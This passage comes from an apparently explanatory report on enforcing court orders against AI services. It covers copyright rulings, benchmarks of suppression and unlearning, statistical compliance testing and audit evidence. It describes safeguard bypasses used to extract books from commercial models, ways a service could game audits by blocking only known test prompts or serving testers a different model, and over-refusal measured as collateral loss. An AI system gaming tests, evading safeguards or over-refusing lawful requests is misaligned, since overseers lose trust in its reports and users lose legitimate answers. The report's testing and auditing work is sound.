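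The High Court in London had reached a different conclusion in *Getty Images v Stability AI* in November 2025. Getty, which licenses photographs, accused Stability of training the image generator Stable Diffusion on its pictures. It abandoned its claim about the training, which had not taken place in the United Kingdom, and argued instead that the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country.

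In her judgment, published by The National Archives, Joanna Smith accepted that an electronic file could be an infringing copy, but held that any infringing copy must at some point have contained a copy of the work. In an earlier case, a memory chip had counted as an infringing copy only while it held the copied data. Smith found that Stable Diffusion's weights had never held Getty's pictures, even though Stability had copied pictures to train them.

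The two courts had different facts before them, although The Decoder describes their rulings as contradictory. The Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorised the songs. Getty did not claim that the weights contained any of its pictures, and it offered no evidence that the model had memorised one. The technical experts in London agreed that Stable Diffusion can sometimes memorise training images. An English court could therefore follow Smith's reasoning and still treat a model that had memorised a song as a copy.

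An expert witness in the London case noted that one set of training images took up about 220 terabytes, while the weights of an early version of Stable Diffusion took up 3.44 gigabytes. The weights are about 64,000 times smaller, so they cannot hold all the images. They could still hold a few, and the words of nine songs need only about 20 kilobytes.

Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on 16 December 2025. The reasons in the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025) include that no court had considered the question before and that reasonable lawyers may disagree about it. The Court of Appeal heard the appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, but does not appear to have ruled yet.

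Even if Getty wins, the result may not affect services hosted abroad. Smith found that downloading the weights in the United Kingdom would count as importing them, but that using Stability's hosted service would not, because the model stays on foreign servers. A developer could comply by ending UK downloads while continuing to offer the same model there through a hosted service.

### Copies that people have already downloaded

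Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own computer without the developer's system prompt, filters or classifiers, and train away its refusals. An order against the developer can change only its future releases and the services it hosts.

Smith found that people in the United Kingdom had downloaded two families of Stable Diffusion models many times, "perhaps running into millions". Getty won part of a separate trade mark claim about watermarks that appeared in generated pictures, and Stability gave the court an undertaking, a binding promise. Getty asked for a penal notice, a formal warning of punishment for contempt, to be attached. Smith refused, partly because Stability had retired every version concerned, although retiring a model does not disable the copies people have already downloaded.

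A deletion order would not usually bind a stranger who had downloaded a model earlier and ran it independently. The Everalbum order, for example, bound the company, its staff and anyone who knew of the order and was working with them.

A rights holder can ask the websites that host a model to remove it, or sue people who publish prohibited outputs. Removal makes the model harder to find, but other users may already have uploaded compressed copies or new models trained from it. Perez warns of a similar difficulty with AI agents, where stopping an activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere.

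Releasing a corrected version does not replace the old one either. The licence for early versions of Stable Diffusion required users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version, but nothing in the downloaded weights enforces this. If an operator drops an expert from FlexOlmo, anyone who downloaded the full model still has that expert. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to remove prohibited material before release, when it may not yet know what a court will prohibit.

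## Side-by-side tests of suppression and collateral loss

The results so far cannot be ranked, because the researchers used different models and texts. A filter tested on newspaper articles may look better than unlearning tested on Harry Potter only because the articles are easier to suppress. A fair comparison applies several measures to the same model and the same task.

### The first comparison

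In 2024 Wei and colleagues published CoTaEval, the first such comparison for copyrighted text. They put some CNN articles and book chapters on a blocklist, as if the owners had asked for their removal. They then gave a model the opening of each text and compared the model's continuation with the original.

The tests used two settings. In one, Llama 2 7B had been trained on the articles beforehand, so the text was in its weights. In the other, unmodified versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 70 billion weights were given the text in their input, as they would be after a web search.

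The measures were system prompts, MemFree, four kinds of unlearning and two other changes to how the software picks tokens. One of these adds random noise to the scores of the likeliest tokens. The other, R-CAD, searches for the protected passage, runs the model a second time with that passage in its input, and computes

new score = (1 + α) × score without the passage − α × score with the passage

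Wei and colleagues set α to 3. A token that scores 5 without the passage and 7 with it drops to −1, while a token that scores 4 both times stays at 4.

Eight scores measured how similar each continuation was to the original. Two measured exact matches, five near-copies and one similarity in meaning. The researchers combined them into a win rate, the chance that a suppression measure beats another randomly chosen one on a random text and score. The win rate therefore depends on which measures were compared, and it does not measure how often violations occurred.

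They also tested whether the model could still give facts from the articles, such as who founded Apple. The table shows the main results for memorised articles. MMLU is the general-knowledge test described earlier. The score for protected facts, from 0 to 100, measures how well answers to questions about the blocklisted articles match the correct ones.

| Measure | Win rate | MMLU | Protected facts | Relative speed |
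|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 35.3 | 40.5 | 1.00 |
| System prompt | 54.1% | 34.0 | 33.4 | 1.00 |
| Random noise | 28.9% | 14.7 | 3.3 | 0.99 |
| MemFree | 24.8% | 35.3 | 36.2 | 0.94 |
| R-CAD | 41.7% | 35.3 | 40.5 | 0.53 |
| Gradient ascent | 30.3% | 27.9 | 26.9 | 1.00 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain set | 64.1% | 15.8 | 16.9 | 1.00 |
| Training to answer "I don't know" | 66.2% | 33.1 | 28.3 | 1.00 |

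No measure did well on everything. Training the model to answer "I don't know" suppressed the articles best and barely changed MMLU, but it lowered the score for protected facts by 30% and the score for similar articles that nobody had asked to remove by 39%. The researchers chose the strongest unlearning settings that kept at least 40% of the factual scores, so gentler settings would have preserved more facts but suppressed less text.

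R-CAD switches on only when its search finds a closely matching passage. The factual questions did not trigger it, so it seems to have no drawback except the extra time it takes. When the researchers made sure that it found the right article, the score for protected facts fell from 40.5 to 5.7.

When the text was in the input, the system prompt had the highest win rate on news for the smaller model, at 59%. For the larger model, its win rate was 28%, compared with 63% for MemFree. MemFree left the larger model's MMLU score at 61.9 but lowered its score on similar articles from 62.4 to 60.1 and on the protected articles from 59.5 to 51.4.

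Each unlearning method also needed about 30 chip-hours of searching for good settings, which Wei and colleagues consider impractical for frequent requests. That is only about $60 at $2 per chip-hour, but a commercial model would need far more computing.

### Newer models

In their BloomScrub experiments, Zhang and colleagues extended CoTaEval to the worst case, which matters more to a court than the average. On New York Times articles, the longest match with an original was 542 characters both without protection and with a system prompt. R-CAD reduced it to 291, MemFree to 73 and BloomScrub to 54. On CNN articles, R-CAD had a better win rate than BloomScrub, 65% against 53%, but its longest match was 218 characters against 50. R-CAD also produced garbled words such as "windsstrengthened".

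Zhang, Hu and Wan (2025), in *SCOPE*, repeated much of CoTaEval on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. Their own method splits the model's internal state into many separate features, finds those that respond more to copyrighted texts than to general ones, and sets them to zero when they become too active. These are the results for news articles on Llama 3:

| Measure | Win rate | MMLU | Protected facts |
|---|---|---|---|
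| None | 16.3% | 63.5 | 59.3 |
| System prompt | 24.7% | 63.2 | 59.2 |
| Random noise | 41.2% | 45.8 | 14.7 |
| MemFree | 64.3% | 62.8 | 53.5 |
| R-CAD | 66.9% | 62.4 | 58.8 |
| SCOPE | 70.2% | 63.1 | 59.2 |

When He and colleagues tested MemFree on copyrighted novels, they also tried a system prompt. The prompt hardly reduced copying, and with Qwen 2.5 72B copying rose slightly. But these were base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, so the result is weak evidence about chatbots.

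Their own method, Anchored Decoding, runs a second, "safe" model trained only on openly licensed text and combines the two models' probabilities for each token:

P(token) ∝ P_safe(token)^w × P_main(token)^(1 − w)

The software raises w when the combined probabilities would otherwise differ too much from the safe model's. Suppose the main model gives the next word of a memorised song a probability of 95% and another word 3%, while the safe model gives them 1% and 30%. With w = 0.5, the two words become about equally likely.

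Anchored Decoding removed at least 75% of the excess copying in all six comparisons and ran about 1.1 times slower than the main model alone. In the one comparison where MemFree also reached 75%, 53% of the claims in biographies written with Anchored Decoding were correct, against 37% with MemFree. Anchored Decoding needs no list of protected works, but the operator must have a suitable safe model.

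The most recent comparison is by Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *CopyShield*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on five old novels, including *Dracula*, and tested three ways to reduce copying. Without protection, Llama copied 26% of the words in the passages it continued. Subtracting the predictions of a small model trained on the novels only reduced this to 19–20%.

Training Llama to prefer refusals for book passages and answers for factual questions cut copying to 0.2%, but it also raised the share of repetitive answers to factual questions from 8% to 58%. The same training did not make Mistral more repetitive, but it reduced copying less, from 14% to 5.5%.

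The third measure was a classifier that reads the model's internal state and refuses requests before the model writes anything. It cut Llama's copying to 3%, but also refused 16% of simple questions, such as who Jonathan Harker is, and 84% of requests to describe scenes. *CopyShield* treats refusing to describe a scene as a success, because a detailed description may copy the plot. Under an order that covers only the text, many of those refusals would be collateral loss. Xu and colleagues likewise count wrong answers about Harry Potter as successful forgetting.

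Several findings from 2024 still hold. MemFree makes models lose some protected facts, random noise ruins their factual answers, and R-CAD roughly halves their speed. Alshehyari and colleagues also found that no method was best on every metric. SCOPE and Anchored Decoding come closer to that, but their own developers ran those tests and did not include unlearning.

The poor results for system prompts may not apply to current commercial models, which follow system prompts much better than the models tested. Most of these measures require access to a model's weights or token probabilities, so the researchers used open models, often small or old ones. The 2024 unlearning results are also dated, because Wei and colleagues did not test NPO or RMU.

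### Why general benchmarks miss the damage

MMLU has about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. If a measure removed everything a model knew about one songwriter, and two of those questions concerned that songwriter, the score would fall by at most 0.014 percentage points, which is too little for anyone to notice.

The damage from unlearning tends to be greatest close to the forgotten material. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) shows why in linear regression, a simple model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. One step of gradient ascent on a forgotten example f changes the prediction for another example q by

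η × e × (x_f · x_q)

Here η is the step size, e is the error on f, and x_f · x_q measures how much the two inputs have in common. If they have nothing in common, the prediction for q does not change. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found the same pattern in language models: answers degraded most on the retained examples that produced internal states closest to those of the forget set.

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured this with questions that varied in how closely they related to a forgotten topic. For one topic, the 1986 Challenger disaster, the closest questions were about the same space shuttle but not the disaster, such as the year of its first flight. Others were about the Columbia disaster or more distant space missions. The table shows the percentage of questions Llama 3.2 3B answered correctly after unlearning with an older set of training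 examples.

| Method | General knowledge | Distant topics | Close topics | Same shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 48 | 36 | 44 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain set | 64 | 19 | 14 | 0 |
| NPO | 85 | 38 | 21 | 16 |
| RMU | 84 | 45 | 38 | 0 |
| JensUn, which trains refusals | 88 | 43 | 36 | 0 |

After JensUn, the model's general knowledge improved slightly, but it lost every fact it had known about the shuttle. After RMU, it lost those facts too, yet at least one wording of the questions could still recover every fact about the disaster that RMU was supposed to remove. The figures in the last column are all multiples of four, which suggests that they rest on only 25 questions, but a fall from 44% to zero is too large to be chance.

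The damage extended to questions about the spelling of "Challenger". When asked which letter is the first to appear twice in the word, all the unlearned models except the researchers' own answered wrongly or wrote gibberish.

Including close neighbours in the retain set raised gradient ascent's accuracy across all the retained questions from 24% to 45%, not far below the original model's 51%, but did not improve NPO's. The researchers tested on different questions from those used in training. A company should do the same, because a model can learn to answer a known list of questions.

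Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, made models forget harmful texts and then asked harmless questions containing words from those texts. For example, a text about mixing chemicals for a bomb might lead to a question about mixing ingredients in cooking. Up to 75.2% of the answers received the lowest possible score, although the original model could answer the questions. On a second set of questions about broader topics, the figure reached 98.7%, but the researchers had used an automated search to find questions the models would fail, so ordinary users would see far fewer failures. Adding the failed questions to the retain set repaired some of the damage but created new gaps elsewhere.

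To test neighbouring knowledge, *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) samples 30 facts within three links of each forgotten fact in a database of facts, and reports the results on them separately from MMLU. *PreUnlearn* (2026) proposes checking for likely damage before unlearning begins.

### A dozen questions about one song

The same approach works for measures other than unlearning. Suppose the earlier two lines about a lantern come from the song "Harbour Wall" by Ada Lind, an invented songwriter. A court forbids a chatbot from displaying the lyrics but allows it to quote one line in a review.

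The operator considers two measures. A title rule blocks every request that contains the words "harbour wall". A six-word filter blocks every reply that contains six consecutive words of the song. The table shows how each measure affects twelve lawful requests, assuming the model could answer all of them before either was applied.

| Request | Title rule | Six-word filter |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote "Harbour Wall"? | Blocked | Answered |
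| What is "Harbour Wall" about? | Blocked | Answered |
| How did critics receive "Harbour Wall"? | Blocked | Answered |
| Quote the first line of "Harbour Wall" for my review | Blocked | Blocked |
| Why did a court restrict "Harbour Wall"? | Blocked | Answered |
| How do engineers repair a harbour wall? | Blocked | Answered |
| What else has Ada Lind written? | Answered | Answered |
| Where did Ada Lind grow up? | Answered | Answered |
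| Which poets use the tide as an image of loss? | Answered | Answered |
| Write a new song about a lost lantern | Answered | Answered |
| Recite a sea shanty from 1850 | Answered | Answered |
| What makes the tide turn? | Answered | Answered |

If no MMLU question mentions a harbour wall and no answer quotes the song, the title rule and the filter both leave the MMLU score unchanged, but the title rule still fails six of the twelve requests and the filter fails one. The title rule is also worse at suppression, because a user can type "I left my lantern on" and ask the model to continue.

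The tester should count only questions that the system could answer before:

collateral loss = questions answered well before but not after / questions answered well before

This gives 50% for the title rule and 8% for the filter. Without the restriction, the operator could be blamed for gaps the model always had.

Twelve questions can reveal a problem but are too few to measure it. If the tester drew them at random from a much larger pool, six failures would be consistent with a true loss of 21% to 79%. About 400 questions would narrow the margin to five percentage points either way. The tester should also weight the questions by how often people ask them. If 90% of the lawful requests in this area name the song, the title rule blocks at least that share.

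Tests for an order against a false claim need different neighbouring topics. For Campact, these would include who funds the organisation, what it campaigns for, what the Hamburg court decided, and which other organisations do receive tax money. The test should also include requests to correct the false claim. If the measure is a classifier, the test should cover the lawful work most similar to the prohibited kind as well, such as routine coding in the case of Fable 5.

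## Testing compliance from outside

An outsider can test a service without the company's help by sending requests like any other customer. This black-box access allows queries but no inspection of the model's weights. One dated record of a request and a reply containing the banned lyric is enough to prove a breach. The record should name the product, the account and the settings, and state how many requests the tester sent in all, because one lyric in three attempts suggests a much higher violation rate than one in 30,000.

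Proving compliance is harder than proving a violation, because the next request could still produce one. A tester can show at most that the violation rate is probably below some figure.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose a tester draws n requests at random from those that users send, and the true violation rate is p. The chance that none of the n replies contains a violation is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

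If n independent tests find no violations, the tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any violation rate p that would make that result less than 5% likely. The probability of finding no violations is about e^(−pn), which equals 0.05 when pn = ln 20, or about 3. The upper bound on the violation rate is therefore about 3/n.

The table applies this to a service that receives a million relevant requests a day.

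| Clean requests | Highest violation rate still plausible | Violations per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 1 |

A model that passes a test of 3,000 requests could still commit 1,000 violations a day if it handles a million similar requests daily. Ruling out a violation rate above one in a million with 95% confidence takes about three million requests without a violation. At one cent each, those requests would cost $30,000, and the tester would also have to check three million replies.

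These figures are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. But tests often find no violations even when the true rate is above zero. The service in the earlier example had a violation rate of one in 10,000, which produced five violations a day. A test of 3,000 requests to that service would find no violations about 74% of the time.

The limit rises to about 4.7/n if the tester finds one violation and 6.3/n if the tester finds two. It also rises if the tester misses any violations. The medical paper *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which recommends the 3/n rule for drug trials that find no side effects, advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If an automatic checker recognises only 80% of prohibited outputs, the tester needs 3,750 clean replies instead of 3,000 to support the same claim.

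### Random requests and deliberate searches

The 3/n limit applies only to the kinds of requests in the sample. Only the company has the logs of what users ask, so an outsider usually has to guess at a realistic mix.

Even a perfect sample can miss the most dangerous requests. Suppose one request in 100,000 uses a wording that always produces the banned lyric, and no other wording does. A random test of 3,000 requests would miss that wording 97% of the time. If someone then posted it online, thousands of people could use it the same day, and the violation rate would jump even though the service had not changed.

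Testers therefore also need to search for violations. They can reword requests, translate them, spread them over several messages and follow up on replies that come close to a violation. One success proves that violations are possible but does not show how often ordinary users see them.

A search that finds nothing gives no limit like 3/n. The tester chose the requests, so they are not a random sample, and someone with a better idea may succeed at the first attempt. In *Extracting books from production language models*, the main procedure got no text from GPT-4.1 beyond the first chapter of any book, because the model refused to continue. A more laborious procedure recovered further text from the same model, so the first result depended as much on the procedure as on the model.

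A report on compliance should therefore give the results of the two kinds of test separately. For the random requests, it should give the violation rate and its upper limit. For the search, it should describe who tried, for how long, and with what success.

### How likely a text is to appear

When the order names a fixed text, a tester can ask how many attempts a user would need to obtain it. Hayes and colleagues call this approach probabilistic extraction. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number of attempts needed for a chance q of at least one success is

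n = log(1 − q) / log(1 − p)

Pythia 12B reproduced the passage described earlier with a probability of 16.2% per try, so a tester would need 17 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For a passage with a probability of one in 10,000, the tester would need about 30,000 attempts.

The researchers tried this on 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron that were in the models' training data. Pythia 12B reproduced 3.07% of the passages with greedy sampling and 16.07% with random sampling and enough attempts. Greedy sampling also made Pythia 1B look more prone to reproduce training text than the similar-sized GPT-Neo 1.3B, while repeated random sampling showed the opposite. A court that compares a model before and after a fix could be misled in the same way.

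Given enough attempts, a model might produce any text by luck. Hayes and colleagues checked this with emails that Pythia 2.8B had not been trained on. After 500,000 attempts, 4.4% of the training emails had at least a 90% chance of having appeared, compared with 0.3% of the unseen emails.

An outsider who receives only text has to prompt the model many times and count the exact copies. Anyone who can see the model's token probabilities can instead calculate p directly by multiplying the probabilities of the passage's tokens. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) explains that p equals the share of exact copies that a large number of attempts would produce.

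The shortcut works only for exact copies, which may be a small part of the problem. The law article *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that a model can sometimes produce a near-verbatim copy of a work even when nobody can extract it word for word. The passage from *Orlando* mentioned earlier is nearly such a case.

### Estimating very rare outputs

Researchers have found ways to estimate rare violations without millions of attempts. Angell and colleagues alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful replies more readily, sample from the altered copy, and correct for the alteration:

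estimated rate = average of [P(reply) / Q(reply)] × v

P and Q are the probabilities that the original and the altered model give to the reply, and v is 1 if the reply is a violation and 0 otherwise. Suppose half of the altered model's replies contain the lyric, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely than the altered one to write each of those replies. The average is then 0.5 × 1/5,000, or one in 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of about one in 10,000.

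Jones and colleagues address a different gap, between the few requests in a test and the many that a deployed service receives. They estimate the probability p that each test request produces the unwanted behaviour and convert it into a score, −log(−log p). The highest score tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the actual risk in 86% of the tests on dangerous chemical and biological information.

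That is accurate enough to warn a developer, but with an error of a factor of ten either way, a forecast of ten violations a day could mean one or a hundred. The forecast also assumes that the test requests resemble the real ones, so it cannot account for a new way of tricking the model.

For still rarer events, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) breaks an improbable outcome into a chain of likelier steps. For example, nine steps that each have a one-in-ten chance give a combined probability of one in a billion. So far, the method has been shown to work only for single tokens in very small models, with at most four layers.

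Angell's and Parulekar's methods require access to the model's internals. Jones and colleagues mostly used token probabilities, which an outsider could estimate only by repeating each request many times. These methods are therefore more useful to the company, or to an expert with court-ordered access, than to a claimant with an ordinary account.

### Books recovered from commercial models

Black-box testing can still produce strong evidence. *Extracting books from production language models* describes attempts between mid-August and mid-September 2025 to recover 13 published books, 11 of them under copyright in the United States, from four commercial models.

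They measured success by near-verbatim recall, or nv-recall:

nv-recall = words recovered in long matching passages / words in the book

Software finds runs of words that appear in the same order in the model's output and the book, and joins runs separated by only a few differing words. It then discards every passage with fewer than 100 matching words. This rule misses some real copying, but it makes chance matches very unlikely. The table gives the results for the first Harry Potter novel.

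| Model | nv-recall | Longest passage, in words | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Claude also reproduced nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*, which is in copyright in the United States, and of two older books that are not. Most of the other runs recovered 10% of a book or less, but a low percentage can still be a lot of text. GPT-4.1's 4.0% was about 3,200 words, and Grok's 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* was about 3,700.

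Gemini and Grok complied with the researchers' first request unmodified, while Claude and GPT-4.1 complied only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards. This difference could matter under an order like the one in Guangzhou, which covers what users get from ordinary prompts. The figures can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each model and mostly reported its best single run.

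All four models are now old. The researchers reported the results to the companies on 9 September 2025 and published after a 90-day wait. By then Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's consumer app, but the procedure still worked on some of the systems. Nobody appears to have published the same test on their replacements.

The study also included a control, a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models had finished training. None of the models could continue it. Cooper, who worked on the study, criticises *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) for lacking such a control. That paper's prompts contained detailed summaries, each about half as long as the excerpt the model was supposed to recall. A book of 300 excerpts led to 30,000 replies, roughly 100 times as much text as the book itself, and even a short match with any part of the book counted. Without running the same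 procedure on a book that was not in the models' training data, nobody can tell how many of these matches came from the summaries or from chance.

A claimant who wants to prove memorisation should keep the protected words out of the prompt, count only long matches, and repeat the test with a text that the model could not have been trained on. A claimant enforcing an order against displaying a song does not need to prove memorisation, but the company will still have a good objection if the claimant typed in the lyric first.

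### Passing a test without complying

A company that learns which requests a tester used can block only those. In the Grok case, the companies asked Offlimits for its exact prompts and later reported that Grok refused them. Their report did not show whether similar requests still worked.

Companies have a legitimate reason to ask for the test requests, since engineers can hardly fix a failure they cannot reproduce. The tester can randomly split the requests into two halves and disclose only one. Suppose each half contains 500 requests and produces 15 violations at first, and the company announces a fix after receiving one half. If a second test finds no violations in the disclosed half and 15 in the secret one, the company has probably blocked the known requests and little else. If the fix had worked equally well on both halves, the chance of all 15 remaining violations falling in the secret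 half would be about one in 33,000. The tester can deposit the secret half with the court in advance to prove that it did not pick the requests after seeing the replies.

A service could also treat testers differently from other users, since it can recognise a regulator by its internet address, a known account or a burst of similar requests. Many services already vary their rules by location, as xAI said it did for Minnesota, so the technology to do this exists. To avoid being recognised, testers can use ordinary accounts, paid and unpaid, on ordinary devices in several places, and spread their requests over several days, mixed with unrelated ones. A company's terms of use may forbid automated testing or accounts under another name, so a claimant may want the court's permission first.

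A clean result also goes out of date, because the 3/n limit describes only the system that the tester queried, and an update can change the model, the system prompt or a classifier overnight. A foundation that sends 100 requests a day collects 3,000 in a month, but it cannot add them together if the company updated the service halfway through. Testers should repeat at least a short test on each app and the API after every known update, and at irregular intervals in between.

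### Is the same model answering?

The company could also send the tester's requests to a safer model than the one its customers use. Researchers have developed tests for a related fraud, in which a provider charges for one model and secretly runs a cheaper one.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two collections of replies to the same prompts. Their best tests use a measure called maximum mean discrepancy:

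MMD² = average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

If one model wrote both collections, replies from A resemble those from B as much as they resemble one another, and the gap is close to zero. To decide whether a gap is larger than chance would produce, the software shuffles the replies between the two collections many times and counts how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the original. With an average of ten replies per prompt, a simple version of the test detected a range of changes to a model with a median success rate of 77.4%. In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that replies from 11 of them differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had released.

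A tester could use the same method to compare a known test account with an ordinary one, without either model's weights. But the method is easy to defeat. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that when a provider substituted another model on a random 20% of requests, the test did no better than chance. It also found large differences between copies of the same model running on different software, so an honest provider could fail the test.

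Other tests compare a service's replies with replies from the model it claims to use. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) scores each reply and ranks it among replies that the tester generates with a local copy of that model. A reply produced by the claimed model is equally likely to land at any rank. In comparisons of five open models, this test was better than the discrepancy measure at detecting that a model had been completely replaced.

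The most recent, *API-TAIL* (2026), looks for individual replies that the claimed model would have been very unlikely to write. It works in three steps:

1. The tester runs each reply through a local copy of the claimed model and measures how surprising its words are, compared with what that model would normally write.
2. Software adjusts for a temperature setting that the provider may have changed, since this affects all replies together.
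3. It counts the replies that remain more than three standard deviations too surprising, and raises an alarm if there are more than an honest service would produce.

The researchers tested 26 apparently honest services, and the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each. When a substitute answered 10% of requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, using 200 requests that cost less than 16 cents in total. The two older methods never detected the main substitutes at that rate with short replies.

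The test almost always missed one substitute, the previous release of a Qwen model running on its developer's own platform. With ordinary user settings, the test did not detect the substitution when the older model answered 10% of the requests, and detected it only 7% of the time when that share rose to 25%.

That weakness matters for court orders, where the two models would probably be closely related. If a company trained one version to refuse nine songs and kept the old version for most customers, the two would write nearly identical answers about cooking or tax. A tester would be more likely to notice the difference by asking about the songs from both accounts. *API-TAIL* also requires the claimed model's weights, which outsiders do not have for Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini.

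A positive result doesn't prove a breach either. Anthropic openly passes some biology requests to a different model, and an order that prohibits an output doesn't stop the company from doing so. The identity test can only show that results from the test account may not apply to other users.

### When testing is itself a crime

The order against xAI also prohibits child pornography, which outsiders generally may not test for because a successful test would produce it. In many countries it is a crime to make or possess such images, even synthetic ones, and a good motive is often no defence.

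The exceptions are narrow. English law lets people make such images when necessary for a criminal investigation or criminal proceedings, which covers the police and those who work with them. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting approved AI developers and child-protection organisations test whether models can produce such images. American federal law has no general exception for safety research.

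A developer without such permission can still test parts of its system, such as whether its classifier estimates age correctly in lawful pictures of clothed people and whether the service rejects requests to undress adults. It may also be able to test whether the input classifier rejects forbidden requests while the image generator is disconnected, so that no picture can result. These tests don't measure the complete service's violation rate. An outsider who comes across an illegal image should report it to the police or a recognised hotline and not copy it as evidence.

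### China's numerical standard

None of the court orders described earlier sets an acceptable violation rate, but a Chinese national standard for public AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, sets similar thresholds. It took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the standard, including its thresholds, as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026).

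| What the tester measures | Threshold | Smallest sample |
|---|---|---|
| Replies free of all 31 listed risks | At least 90% | 1,000 questions |
| Refusals of questions the model should refuse | At least 95% | 300 questions |
| Refusals of questions the model should answer | At most 5% | 300 questions |

The first threshold is in the standard's main text, and the other two are in an appendix of reference methods. The "T" in the standard's name marks it as recommended, though it is meant to support the official registration of AI services. CSET considers it unclear how far China can enforce the stricter parts while its AI companies compete fiercely.

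A model that refuses every question passes the first refusal threshold but fails the second, so a provider cannot comply simply by over-blocking. The questions a model should answer include ones about China's political system, history and religious beliefs, where a cautious provider would be tempted to refuse everything. The Dutch penalty against xAI includes no similar limit on over-blocking.

The refusal test covers political and discriminatory content. Defamation, the use of someone's likeness and infringement of intellectual property fall under the 90% threshold instead. That would be very lenient for a court order, because a service could give a prohibited reply to one test question in ten and still pass. The threshold also applies to the model's unprocessed output, so filtering replies afterwards would apparently not help a provider meet it. An outsider who queries the public service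 sees only the reply after any filtering or other processing.

With samples of 300, results depend considerably on chance. A model passes the first refusal test if it answers no more than 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse. A model with a true refusal rate of only 93% would pass about one time in ten, while one with a rate of exactly 95% would fail more than four times in ten.

The standard requires at least 500 questions in each of the two banks of refusal questions and calls for monthly updates, which makes it harder to prepare for particular questions. But it also suggests that providers use a bank of risky test questions to improve the model and then test it again. If the second test repeats the questions from the first, a high score may show only that the model has learned those questions.

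## Evidence from inside the company and who examines it

An outsider whose test finds no violations still doesn't know what users ask, how much the service blocks, or what remains in the model's weights. The company can find out all of this, and an examiner with inside access can check it directly. But the company supplies the evidence, so the examiner also has to check that it is genuine and complete.

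### Sworn statements and change records

A sworn statement, like the ones Everalbum had to give for its deletions, is the weakest evidence. It proves only that a named person accepted the risk of prosecution for lying. It doesn't intrude on users' privacy and reveals few trade secrets, but an honest person can swear to something false. In the Grok case, the companies' lawyers sent a letter rejecting any suggestion that the safeguards failed, three days before Offlimits made its video. The letter was not sworn, but the lawyers would have known no more about the system if they had sworn to it. A statement is more useful if it gives the date, the products, the number of test requests and the number of violations, because a court can check those later.

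Configuration files and change records show which system prompt, stored texts and thresholds the company had on a given day. They could provide the baseline that the music publishers in *Concord v Anthropic* lack. The records might show, for example, that an engineer raised a classifier's threshold in May and that nobody repeated the tests.

A company could backdate an entry, but a hash chain makes this hard. A hash is a short code that software computes from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. For each new record m_i, the software computes

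c_i = H(c_(i−1), i, m_i)

where H is the hash function and c_(i−1) is the code for the previous record. Each code therefore depends on every earlier record. If the company sends the latest code to the court every week, it cannot alter an old entry without contradicting a code that the court already holds.

The chain does not prove that an entry was true when it was written, and a company could keep a rule on file that no server uses. To check that a rule is in use, the examiner can send a request that should trigger it and look for the block in the server's log. These records contain little personal data, except for lists of blocked names. Keyword lists and thresholds would help people evade the safeguards, so a court would probably let only the experts see them.

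### Samples of real traffic

Logs of real conversations can show how often the service breaches an order. The 3/n limit still applies to a random sample of these logs, but it now covers the requests users actually send.

Violations are rare, so an examiner may want to read more of the replies that came close to the classifier's threshold. If group h contains N_h replies, and the examiner finds v_h violations among the n_h replies read from it, then

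estimated violations = Σ N_h × v_h / n_h

Suppose a service wrote a million relevant replies yesterday, and 1,000 of them scored just below the threshold. The examiner reads all 1,000 and finds four violations, then reads 3,000 of the other 999,000 and finds none. The best estimate is four violations in total, but by the 3/n rule the other 999,000 could contain almost 1,000 more. Reading replies near the threshold is a quick way to find violations, but only a large sample of the other replies can rule out violations that the classifier does not recognise.

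An examiner inside the company can check users' blocked requests for over-blocking, which outsiders can only estimate from their own test requests. If the examiner draws 400 blocked requests at random and finds that 300 were lawful, about three quarters of all the blocks were mistakes, give or take five percentage points.

A company can distort the sample by leaving out an app, a group of customers or conversations it has deleted. The examiner should therefore generate the random numbers used to select conversations, and compare the size of the log with separate figures such as billing records.

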